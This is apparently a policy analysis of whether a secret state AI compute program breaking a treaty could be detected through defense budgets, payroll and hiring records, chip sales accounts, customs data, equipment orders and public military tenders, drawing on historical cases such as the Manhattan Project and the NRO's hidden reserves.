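China's official defense budget for 2026 is about 1.91 trillion yuan, or $276.9 billion, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. SIPRI's latest estimate is for 2025, when it believes China spent $336 billion. That is 34 percent more than the official 2025 budget, which China Daily's *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%* puts at 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $250 billion. SIPRI's estimate is fairly typical, since CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* reports that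 leading unofficial estimates are about 30 to 40 percent above Beijing's figure.

Other estimates are much higher. The last column of this table divides the gap between each estimate and the official budget by $1.6 billion, the yearly cost of the AI program.

| Estimate of China's military spending | Year | Amount | Above the official budget | Gap in AI programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | 2025 | $336 billion | $86 billion | 54 |
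| Earlier studies, as *Estimating China's Defense Spending* summarizes them | 2024 | $295–309 billion | $63–77 billion | 39–48 |
| *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, own calculation | 2024 | $471 billion | $239 billion | 149 |
| US Senator Dan Sullivan | 2023 | about $700 billion | about $470 billion | about 290 |

Most of this spread has nothing to do with secrecy. Analysts disagree about what to count, for example whether to include the coast guard, the paramilitary police or payments to veterans. They also disagree about how to convert yuan into dollars. Many goods and most labor are cheaper in China, so some analysts replace the market exchange rate with one based on purchasing power, which compares what the same goods cost in each country. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* cites World Bank figures from 2017 that put this rate at 4.2 yuan per dollar for the economy as a whole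 but 9.3 for machinery and equipment. The choice matters a great deal for the official 2024 budget of 1.67 trillion yuan:

1.67 trillion ÷ 4.2 = $398 billion

1.67 trillion ÷ 9.3 = $180 billion.

None of the $218 billion difference comes from hidden spending. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* recommends separate conversion rates for wages, operations and equipment, which is surely better than using one rate for everything. Even so, it presents its $471 billion estimate as one point in a plausible range. An analyst comparing spending over time could avoid the conversion problem by working in yuan, but the disagreement over what to count would remain.

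A sudden change in spending might be easier to see than a steady level. The official budget grew by about 130 billion yuan (almost $19 billion) between 2025 and 2026. The AI program's yearly cost is less than a tenth of that increase. Building a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years would cost about two-thirds of that increase each year. An analyst might notice delays to other purchases, but those delays would have many other possible explanations.

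China would not have to use the defense budget either. CSIS puts China's general public spending at 28.6 trillion yuan in 2024, about $4 trillion. The smaller program would take 0.04 percent of that each year. The government also openly supports AI, so a large grant to a data center company would look normal.

A secret program would take up a larger share of a poorer state's budget. SIPRI estimates that Iran spent $7.4 billion on its military in 2025, so the $5.1 billion site would cost more than two-thirds of that amount. Yet Iran's official figures leave out the oil money that pays for some of its weapons, and SIPRI's regional totals exclude North Korea. The countries where the program would be largest relative to the budget are also those with the least reliable budgets. Budget analysis would work best on a small, open country that publishes detailed accounts, which is not the violator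 that most people worry about.

### What insiders noticed about the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, cost about $2 billion. Vannevar Bush, who led much of the government's wartime research, had estimated $400 million, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011). At first, officials paid for the work with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. When that became too slow, they asked congressional leaders to hide new funds. In 1944, Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for.

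The heading worked. Edmondson searched the floor debate records of both chambers and found no one who questioned the item. The heading sounded reasonable, since any country at war wants to produce weapons faster. Edmondson, who reads spending bills for a living, told Statecraft that the phrase would not have made her suspicious either.

The project's physical size was harder to hide. The Under Secretary of War described the problem to his superior in a February 1945 memo (Patterson 1945, in *Manhattan district*). About 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, and recruiting them had been difficult. Members of Congress heard about the project from constituents, along with rumors of great waste and expensive housing. Harry Truman's Senate committee investigating wasteful war spending decided to visit the site at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department turned it away.

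Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more persistent. He sat on the subcommittee that handled military appropriations and often paid for his own trips to inspect army sites. He became suspicious of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the army would not let him in. Patterson's memo describes a meeting at which Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. The department needed a decision by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate a spending bill on Wednesday. Patterson proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy Engel for the time being.

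By this point, Engel and his colleagues knew that a very large secret project existed, where some of its sites were, and roughly how much it had cost, since Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the figure was $1.2 billion. They did not officially know what it was making. Such knowledge would be very valuable to someone checking a treaty, because it would show them where to look. But it stayed mostly inside the government. When one of the legislators who knew about the hidden money told a reporter, the Speaker of the House appealed to the reporter's patriotism, and the reporter did not publish. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry.

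Still, the secrecy of the atomic bomb project was far from perfect. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 investigations into leaks of classified information.

A covert AI program would be easier to hide from people like Engel than the bomb was. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* puts the bomb's cost at $20 billion to $40 billion in 2011 dollars, four to eight times the $5.1 billion for the AI site. The difference in staff is even larger. A finished data center of this size needs around 160 employees, plus its researchers, and no new towns to house them. Construction would bring in more workers for a year or two, but they could believe they were building an ordinary data center.

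### How the NRO's reserves came to light

In the 1990s, the NRO accumulated about $4 billion that its overseers did not realize it had. In 1994, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked about a $300 million headquarters under construction in Virginia, which officials had been told was for the aerospace company Rockwell. The committee learned that the complex belonged to the NRO and had 30 percent more office space than the agency needed, and that the NRO was paying for it out of operating funds without having asked for a construction budget. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995) reported that these questions led to the discovery of a pool of unspent money.

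Congress paid in advance for satellite programs that ran for several years, and unspent balances grew when the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) spent more slowly than planned. Nobody had stolen the money, which was spread across between 7 and 12 separate programs. The first estimate of the total was about $1 billion, and the next was about $2 billion. In May 1996, members of the U.S. House of Representatives argued over a figure of $4 billion, which the agency's new financial manager had reached by going through all the accounts. Norman Dicks, a Democrat who defended the agency, blamed "lousy bookkeeping". Barney Frank, another Democrat, thought the NRO had been clever because it had managed to spend most of the savings on other things.

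Deutch told the Senate committee that the NRO had reported its balances to Congress every year. The overseers therefore had the figures, or at least could have had them, but no one had added them up and asked why they were so large. People with security clearances and a legal right to ask failed to notice a secret reserve big enough to pay for most of the $5.1 billion AI site. It took almost two years to get from the first questions about the headquarters to the $4 billion total.

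This is poor evidence that auditors would quickly find a covert AI program, though the comparison is imperfect. Unspent money harms nobody and has no suppliers, while a program spending its money would have contracts, deliveries and staff, any of which could attract attention. But the NRO was not trying to break a treaty, so it had less reason than a violator would to mislead its overseers.

### The 2026 request for AI chips

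In the most recent case, the New York Times reported in May 2026 that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for American spy agencies. The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, relied on current and former officials. Congress had not yet approved the money. The administration was also moving $800 million from other uses to get computing power sooner.

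The request was not for a covert program as defined here, since no agreement forbade it. It is still a useful comparison because the amount is so similar. At $5.1 billion per 100,000 H100-equivalents, $9 billion would pay for a site with about 175,000. Before the agencies could have built anything with the money, foreign readers learned the amount, the generation of Nvidia chips the agencies wanted, and that Amazon Web Services hosts most of their classified AI models.

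The White House complained about leaks but did not deny the request. This secret was probably hard to keep because the agencies were short of chips, and people who want a larger budget have a reason to talk about a shortage. The plan also probably leaked more easily because it involved several agencies, Congress and outside companies. A government that knew it was breaking a treaty would tell fewer people and threaten them with harsher punishments. But some of those people would have a stronger motive to speak, because they would be exposing a violation and not just a purchase. The 2026 case cannot show which effect would be larger.

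Edmondson asked people in Congress whether spending could be hidden again as it was in 1944. Many thought somebody would quickly tell the press. She was less certain, because senior members of the national security committees tend to keep secrets, and leaders would tell only a few of them. Her doubt seems reasonable. The $9 billion request shows that large secret purchases can leak in peacetime, but nobody can count the purchases that stayed secret.

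### Without a free press or an independent legislature

All three cases are American, and in each, somebody had the power to make things difficult for the people spending the money. Patterson took Engel seriously because Engel could cause trouble during a debate on army funding. The NRO had to answer to senators who controlled its budget, and its two top officials lost their posts, as Lewthwaite reported in *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*. The White House needed a vote in Congress for its $9 billion.

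A legislature's oversight alone is not enough to inform a foreign government about hidden spending. In 1945, Congress had real power and some of its members had good information, but wartime censorship and loyalty kept what they knew out of the newspapers. In the NRO case, newspapers carried the story within about a year of the first questions, and a treaty partner could have read it. Auditors and committees did more than the press to establish how much money was involved, but the press was more important than the auditors in getting information out of the country.

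China has similarly named institutions, but they are much less independent. Its Finance Ministry gives the National People's Congress a draft budget each March, but the congress has never voted a budget down, and a delegate with Engel's questions would have little leverage and no free newspaper to turn to. China does investigate its own military purchases, and SIPRI notes that a campaign against procurement corruption led to the dismissal of several senior officers and arms industry officials in 2025. These investigators might well find a secret data center, especially if someone was stealing from it. But they work for the same leadership that would have ordered the program, so a foreign government would not learn of their discovery unless one of them defected or somebody intercepted their messages.

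An American violation would have a fair chance of reaching the press, particularly if it lasted several years and needed new money from Congress, while a Chinese or Russian violation would have a much smaller chance. In a treaty between the United States and China, Beijing would therefore learn more from American newspapers and budget hearings than Washington would from Chinese ones. American negotiators would have reason to ask for something in return, since they could not count on a Chinese legislator to question the spending as Engel did.

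## Would salaries and hiring reveal the program?

Salaries alone would be unlikely to reveal a covert program. At ordinary wages, 1,000 technical staff would cost about $136 million a year, and the state that employs them controls nearly all the records of their pay. Hiring is easier to detect because some people with the right skills work abroad, and their employers would notice if they left. But AI researchers change jobs so often that a few hundred departures would not seem unusual.

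### How many people would it employ?

Any headcount for a hypothetical program involves guesswork, but roughly 1,000 technical staff seems reasonable for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps 300 researchers and 700 software engineers. That is about a fifth of Anthropic's workforce, though Anthropic also needs staff to sell its products.

The site itself needs about 160 operators at Microsoft's staffing rate. A guard post staffed day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each guard works around 40 of them, less holidays and sick leave. Ten posts would need about 50 guards. For construction, suppose $200 million of the $330 million budget for land and building work goes to workers who each cost $100,000 a year. That pays for 2,000 years of work, or 1,000 people for two years.

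| Role | People | How long | Would they have to know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 300 | Whole program | Yes |
| Software engineers | 700 | Whole program | Most of them |
| Site operators | 160 | Once the site runs | Not necessarily |
| Guards | 50 | Whole program | No |
| Construction workers | 1,000 | About two years | No |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a longer list of people who could expose undeclared computing power, including the officials who order the violation, the suppliers' staff, and the employees who handle finance, procurement and legal work. Many would see only a small part of the program, such as an invoice or a cooling system. It is harder to hide the program from its researchers, who are also the hardest people to replace.

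### Two payrolls

Anthropic's accounts give a recent figure for market pay. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 1,000 people would cost:

$106,920 × 12 × 1,000 = $1.28 billion a year.

This is slightly more than the yearly cost of the site. The average covers all of Anthropic's employees, so its leading engineers probably earn more.

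Much of the pay at such companies comes as shares. According to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees £87.3 million in wages and about £168 million in shares in 2025. Salaries without shares are far lower. McMurray's *The highest paying AI jobs* reports an average of about $264,000 at Anthropic, based on records of H-1B visas, which let American companies employ skilled foreigners. A secret program has no shares that its staff could sell, so it would have to offer more cash, appeal to patriotism or order people to work for it.

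For state pay, the wage of an ordinary programmer has to serve as a stand-in, since no public pay scale covers a program like this. The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to labor statistics in MobiusEngine Jobs' *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year*. The second payroll is therefore:

$135,980 × 1,000 = $136 million a year.

If a poorer state paid salaries of $80,000, which is only an assumption, the total would fall to $80 million. The earlier estimate of about $440 million for researchers is between the market and state payrolls. That amount would pay for about 340 people at Anthropic's average cost or 3,200 at the ordinary wage.

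A state might have to pay more than ordinary wages to get the best people. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, relays a headhunter's account that new PhD graduates from leading Chinese universities commonly earn 2 to 3 million yuan a year, or about $300,000 to $450,000. The companies have not confirmed these figures. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) found that China had offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. Even so, a hundred bonuses of $700,000 would total only $70 million. A state with enough money for the chips could also pay the staff, and payroll would be a small part of its budget.

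### The records that pay creates

| Record | Who normally holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and social insurance | Tax office, pension and health funds | Each person's employer and pay |
| Salary deposits | The employer's and employees' banks | Who pays whom, how much and when |
| Housing | Landlords, lenders, land registries | Technical staff moving to the same area |
| Company accounts | The company and the company register | Number of staff and total pay |
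| Work visas | Immigration office | Foreign recruits and their salaries |
| Shares given up | The previous employer | Who left before earning all their shares |

Outsiders can read only a few kinds of salary records. Britain publishes company accounts, which is how newspapers learned what OpenAI pays in London, and the United States releases salary data from visa applications. Those records describe employers who operate openly, but a secret program could leave its staff out of published accounts or list them under a harmless-looking employer.

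To see tax files or bank deposits, a foreign intelligence service would usually need an agent in the right office or access to that office's computers. It would then have to pick out the program's staff from millions of other employees. The easiest way would be to start with a list of known AI researchers and look up who pays them.

Inspectors with treaty access might not need an agent, because they could compare the number of people on a site's payroll with its declared work and then question some of them. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel and requires states to provide access to its records. This would help most at sites that inspectors already know about, since they can't request the payroll of a site they don't know exists.

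Records of forfeited shares are more promising for outsiders because the previous employer may be in another country. An engineer who leaves a large AI company early can give up shares worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company knows who has done so, but it may not know where they went. Reuters notes, for example, that European privacy laws limit how far the Dutch company ASML can track its former employees.

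### Does scarce talent make hiring visible?

Few people can advance frontier AI, so a program that hires hundreds of them would take a noticeable share. Scher reports estimates of this pool ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. A program with 300 researchers would employ 10 percent of a pool of 3,000, but only 1 percent of a pool of 30,000.

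Koopmanschap and Barten include monitoring researchers' employment among the ways to find hidden sites, and an intelligence service could keep a list of 30,000 researchers to monitor. But researchers change jobs often. Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to data that 宁 cites, and the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, partly because rapid hiring pulls the median down. If a secret program took 300 researchers in a year, evenly from five companies with Meta's turnover, each company would lose 60 more people than usual, an increase of about 8 percent.

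High pay does not make a departure suspicious either. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026 after one year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Analysts would learn more from where people go next. After changing jobs, most researchers soon appear at a new company, on a new paper or in a public profile. Someone who appears in none of these places deserves a closer look, but may have retired, joined a secretive trading firm or started a company they are not ready to announce.

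A treaty would make departures even less informative at first. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut effort on it to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, at least 27,000 of a pool of 30,000 would change their work at about the same time. A few hundred recruits could easily go unnoticed among them. After a year or two, however, most of the others would have settled into new jobs, and a group of former colleagues at an unexplained employer would stand out more. Governments would need to compile the list of researchers before the treaty took effect, while they still worked for known companies.

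### A secret Chinese chip project

The chip project that Reuters uncovered shows how secret state hiring can look from outside. A team that included former engineers from ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, built a prototype of one in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. These machines print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The project was secret, run by the state and dependent on rare skills, though it broke no AI agreement and so was not a covert program in the sense used here.

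Some of its recruitment was visible. Government documents described the bonuses, Huawei recruiters had approached ASML employees since at least 2020, and a state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries on its website. A team under ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents in 18 months. In April 2025, Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting employees of Western high-tech companies.

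An analyst could have concluded from this hiring that China was working hard on the technology, but it would have been much harder to tell how far the work had got. The same April, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop it, although the team had already completed the prototype. Reuters learned of the machine from people who knew the project.

AI researchers would probably be harder to follow because many companies and universities employ them, whereas expertise in these machines was concentrated in one company and its suppliers. The project also recruited recently retired engineers, who had no current job to leave, and gave some recruits identity cards under false names. *Peking erzielt Durchbruch im Feldzug gegen Europas Chip-Vormacht* (Vogel, 2026) describes an "invisible company" among the project's disguises. An employer that nobody can explain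 would be a valuable lead, but investigators would first have to find it.

Recruitment abroad often has an innocent explanation. Fortune (2025) describes experienced engineers who gave up Silicon Valley jobs to work in China, and Chinese students who chose startups there because their immigration prospects in the United States were uncertain. One of the startups, Manycore, planned to hire nearly 100 engineers with the latest AI skills. To a former employer, an engineer leaving for Manycore could look much like one leaving for a secret laboratory.

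### Staff who stay on a company's payroll

A state with its own AI companies may not need to recruit anyone. It can borrow their employees, who keep the same employer, salary and tax records. Reuters reports that Huawei did something similar for the chip project, sending employees to offices, factories and research centers across China. Those on semiconductor teams often slept on site and could not go home during the working week, and few others at Huawei knew the scope of the work.

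Salaries and job changes are much less useful as evidence if the program's engineers stay with their existing employer. Nobody resigns, no new employer appears, and the extra cost can go unnoticed in the company's accounts. At a company with Anthropic's wage bill, which is running at $6.8 billion a year, the ordinary pay of 1,000 engineers would be 2 percent of the total. The company might still show other signs, such as researchers who stop publishing or products that fall behind because their teams have shrunk. Colleagues would notice these signs more easily than a foreign government would, so whistleblowers are a useful complement to salary and hiring data.

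A state without leading AI companies has fewer experts to borrow. It would have to recruit abroad or train people at home, which takes years. Monitoring hiring would therefore work better against such a state than against the United States or China.

### What automation changes

AI systems could also do some of the work. Scher notes that frontier AI companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, though people remain important to it. For example, AI could write most of a secret program's code while 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

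That percentage alone would not settle how many engineers the program needed. If each of those changes took as much human time as before, automation would save only 12 percent, and the 700 software engineers would become 616. If people needed only a fifth of the time because they mostly gave directions, the number would be:

700 × 0.88 × 0.2 = 123.

A program with 300 researchers could therefore have a technical staff of about 420 to 920. Hiring would be considerably harder to notice at the lower figure.

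Leading companies' workforces have not shrunk so far. Anthropic's wage bill implies a workforce of about 5,300, and its pool of researchers grew by about 150 percent in the period that 宁 covers. But these companies are racing one another, so they have reason to hire good people even when AI makes each employee more productive. A secret program could accept slower progress to keep its staff smaller, especially if it were copying known methods.

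Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. Monitoring human researchers would then reveal little. A secret site would still need people to replace broken servers and guard the gates, but they are easy to hire and wouldn't need to know what the servers are used for.

The AI systems that replaced the researchers and engineers would also need chips. Cutting the technical staff from 1,000 to 420 would save about $79 million a year at ordinary wages, enough to buy more than 2,000 H100-equivalents. Automation would therefore shift some of the program's spending from salaries, whose records mostly stay inside the country, to hardware that many states have to import.

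## Which purchases leave records that outsiders can read?

Outsiders can learn more about sales of AI chips than about anything else a covert program would buy. Nvidia, the largest seller, publishes its revenue every quarter, and analysts use figures like these to estimate how many chips exist and who owns most of them. They cannot tell from these figures where the chips are. Orders for transformers, cooling and network gear can point to a particular site, but many other industries buy the same equipment, and China can make nearly all of it.

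### Counting chips from sales records

Epoch AI starts its chip count with the sellers' accounts. It reports that Nvidia's revenue from data center computing hardware was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Dividing revenue by average chip prices gives a rough number of chips sold.

Epoch AI next divides the chips among their owners. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but not each company's share. Epoch AI takes the shares from financial analysts, whose figures imply about 21 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Meta in 2024. It then checks them against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of that spending than the year before. That is hard to believe during an AI boom, so Epoch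 AI raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes more detail. It had 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. Each added chip therefore came with:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 watts.

Epoch AI assumes that nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s, because that generation made up 95 percent of Nvidia's unit sales in 2024 and CoreWeave did not install the next generation until early 2025. It therefore uses a figure of 1,472 watts per chip, which includes a share of the power for other computing equipment. An analyst who knew an undeclared site's power capacity and chip type could use such a figure to estimate how many chips it held.

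Epoch AI used methods like these to trace AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, out of a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips. Chinese customers own another 1.12 million, which Epoch AI does not divide among companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and unidentified owners.

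Koopmanschap and Barten set a rough limit of a million hidden chips by assuming that further work can trace many of the chips that have no known owner. The limit is useful, although it is ten times the size of the 100,000-chip program. It also leaves out chips with a known owner, so a state could run its program on chips that belong to one of its own companies, and these would count as traced.

The limit is calculated by subtracting the chips of known owners from total sales, so it does not show where the remaining chips are. Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of the world's computing power to owners but only 15 percent to particular buildings. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the ownership figures do not cover location. They also assign rented chips to the cloud company instead of the customer who uses them.

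The limit is also uncertain because most owners' totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the computing power of Google's own chips at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.4 million is fourteen times the size of a program with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Delivery delays add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but that, assuming installation takes about three months, only 16 million were running. During those months, someone reading the accounts could not tell a chip on its way to a secret site from one waiting for an ordinary data center to open.

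Nvidia's accounts did not reveal the smuggling of its chips into China, because Nvidia had sold them to intermediaries, usually server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Evidence of the smuggling came from criminal indictments and journalists.

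Customs records offer a partly independent check because they track goods instead of revenue. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a customs-based estimate, from a database released in October 2026, that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The ownership accounts put China's share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and smuggling adds about 3 percent. The two methods agree fairly well, given that they cover different periods. But 1 percent of the world's computing power is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, so both estimates could be nearly right and still miss a secret program.

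Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal more than either set alone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100-equivalents at $35,000 each, almost enough for the whole program. An investigator would learn which route to examine, but not who received the servers.

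Chips that China makes for itself leave much weaker evidence. The chips cross no border, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's data are opaque.

### Equipment and services besides chips

Ancillary equipment has to go to a particular place, so its records could reveal an address, which chip accounts lack. A large transformer, for example, can weigh more than a hundred tons, and its manufacturer builds it for a particular grid connection. The table lists the main purchases for a data center, with rough waiting times that change with demand.

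| Purchase | Main suppliers | Typical wait | Other buyers | Can China supply itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, China's TBEA | Two years or more in North America | Grid companies, power stations, smelters | Yes, and it exports them |
| Switchgear, which routes power and cuts it off in a fault | Schneider Electric, ABB, Eaton, Siemens | Several months to over a year | Nearly every large building or factory | Yes |
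| Backup generators | Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce | One to two years | Hospitals, mines, ordinary data centers | Mostly, though foreign brands have long been common in the largest sizes |
| Chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin | Six months to a year | Hospitals, offices, factories | Yes |
| Liquid cooling for servers | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, China's Envicool | A few months to a year | Supercomputing centers | Yes |
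| Optical links | China's Innolight and Eoptolink, America's Coherent | Several months, longer in a shortage | Cloud and telephone companies | Mostly, though some of the chips inside are foreign |
| Storage | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for flash memory; Seagate and Western Digital for disks | Weeks to months, longer in a shortage | All data centers, computer makers | Flash memory yes, hard disks no |
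| Design and commissioning | Engineering firms such as Jacobs and Arup; state design institutes in China | Design starts a year or more before opening | Anyone who builds a large facility | Yes |
| Maintenance contracts | The equipment makers and local contractors | Starts when the site opens | All owners of such equipment | Yes, for Chinese equipment |
| Rented cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave; Alibaba and Huawei in China | Days to months | AI companies, banks, universities | Yes, but chips are scarce |

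Purchases of liquid cooling and fast optical links are the strongest evidence of a computing site, because few other buyers need them in quantity. Switchgear is the weakest evidence. A transformer order gives the earliest warning, but it shows only that somebody will use a lot of electricity. A site that generates its own power would need gas turbines or engines instead, and buyers of large turbines often wait several years.

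*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes using suppliers' disclosures to find hidden sites. Some disclosures are public, such as annual reports, announcements of large orders and advertisements that describe a satisfied customer. A supplier's private documents would be much more useful. A chiller manufacturer that sends engineers to start up its machines has to know the address, and its warranty records list the serial numbers of the machines at that address. If suppliers disclosed their deliveries, inspectors could compare the addresses with the sites a state had declared. This approach depends on suppliers that the suspected state does not control, so it is more promising for a country that imports its equipment than for China.

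Services bring outsiders to the site, but the outsiders do not always realize what they are seeing. Epoch AI describes a case in which a broker arranged a $120 million order of AI servers for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. The visit gave Nvidia a chance to notice where its products were going, but evidently did not keep them out of China. Epoch AI includes the chips in its list of alleged smuggling.

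A program that rented its computing power would not need to buy its own transformers or chillers. The cloud company would know who paid and how many chips they used, but might not know who the customer was working for. Renting 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, since this is about an eighth of what CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025. Outsiders have less information than the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates usage for only five leading developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a rule requiring companies to identify their customers, or a similar measure, to learn how China uses computing power. A state that rented from a cloud company it controlled could keep even the customer records from leaving the country.

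### Which orders would fit an AI site?

The 130 MW site with 100,000 H100s has about 114 MW of computing equipment. It needs two large transformers if each has to carry the full load when the other fails. A large chiller removes about 5.3 MW of heat, so the site needs:

114 ÷ 5.3 = about 22 chillers.

Keeping everything running through a power cut would take about 44 diesel generators of 3 MW each. An AI site might buy fewer, because a training run can restart from saved progress. Each of the 12,500 servers has eight high-speed links, so the network needs at least 100,000 before counting those between switches.

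The table compares these orders with those of other places that draw 130 MW. The figures for the other places are rough and based on the assumption that an ordinary server draws about half a kilowatt.

| Order | AI site | Ordinary data center | Factory | Cryptocurrency mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 2 | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Large chillers | About 22 | Similar | Depends on the product | Few or none |
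| Diesel generators | Up to about 44 | About 44 | A few | Few or none |
| Servers | 12,500, drawing about 9 kW each | About 230,000, drawing about 0.5 kW each | Few | Tens of thousands of single-purpose machines |
| High-speed links | At least 100,000 | Many, mostly slower | Few | Few |

No single purchase identifies the site. The transformers would suit any of the four, and places that use this much power are not rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Chillers make a mine unlikely, and a large order of fast links makes a factory unlikely. The best sign that the site is not an ordinary data center is that it has relatively few servers that each use a lot of power. Racks of Nvidia's newer chips also need liquid cooling, which ordinary data centers seldom use.

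An analyst would look for a buyer that ordered transformers and chillers for 130 MW, about 100,000 fast data links, and far fewer servers than that much power would normally support. Orders for manufacturing equipment would count against the buyer running a secret AI program.

However, the most informative orders come last. Links and servers arrive in the final months, so the site would be almost ready to use by the time the project's purpose became clear. The analyst also has to know that all the orders belong to one project. If separate contractors buy the equipment, each supplier may see only its own part.

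The pattern is weaker if the program is split among many sites. With twenty sites of 5,000 chips each, every site would need only one or two large chillers, as a big hospital might. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less publicity, so they leave fewer traces. It would still be unusual for one organization to buy all 100,000 links.

A matching set of orders would show that somebody was building an AI data center, which may be legal. Investigators would then have to check whether the state had declared the site. Without a list of declared sites, they could not tell which of the country's new AI data centers broke the agreement.

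### What public tenders have revealed

Chinese state bodies, including the armed forces, publish many of their tenders and contracts. Reuters used such documents in January 2024 to report that military and state bodies were buying Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg used similar ones in July 2025 to describe data centers planned in Xinjiang. Other researchers have analyzed much larger collections.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied Chinese military contracts for several years. Its *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020. Its *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one. Vendors from outside the traditional defense sector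 won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. The military has to tell commercial companies what it wants to buy, which helps explain why it publishes so much.

Award notices name the winners, while requests for proposals describe what the military hopes to get. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of requests from the same two years to identify the military's priorities. Some requests name exact chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a May 2025 request from a military laboratory for sixteen H100s, and a 2024 request to rent 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier with Nvidia chips. The paper reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023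 and 2026.

Scher and colleagues' strict draft treaty would let no one keep more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. Public tenders can reveal purchases at that limit, which no satellite would notice. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot judge from the documents how many American chips the military uses.

In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, and used them to identify 374 companies, including shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. Some sellers disguised American chips inside servers they called domestic, so a search for "Nvidia" would have missed those contracts. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and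 academies asked for particular chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. The records do not show whether these buyers received restricted chips.

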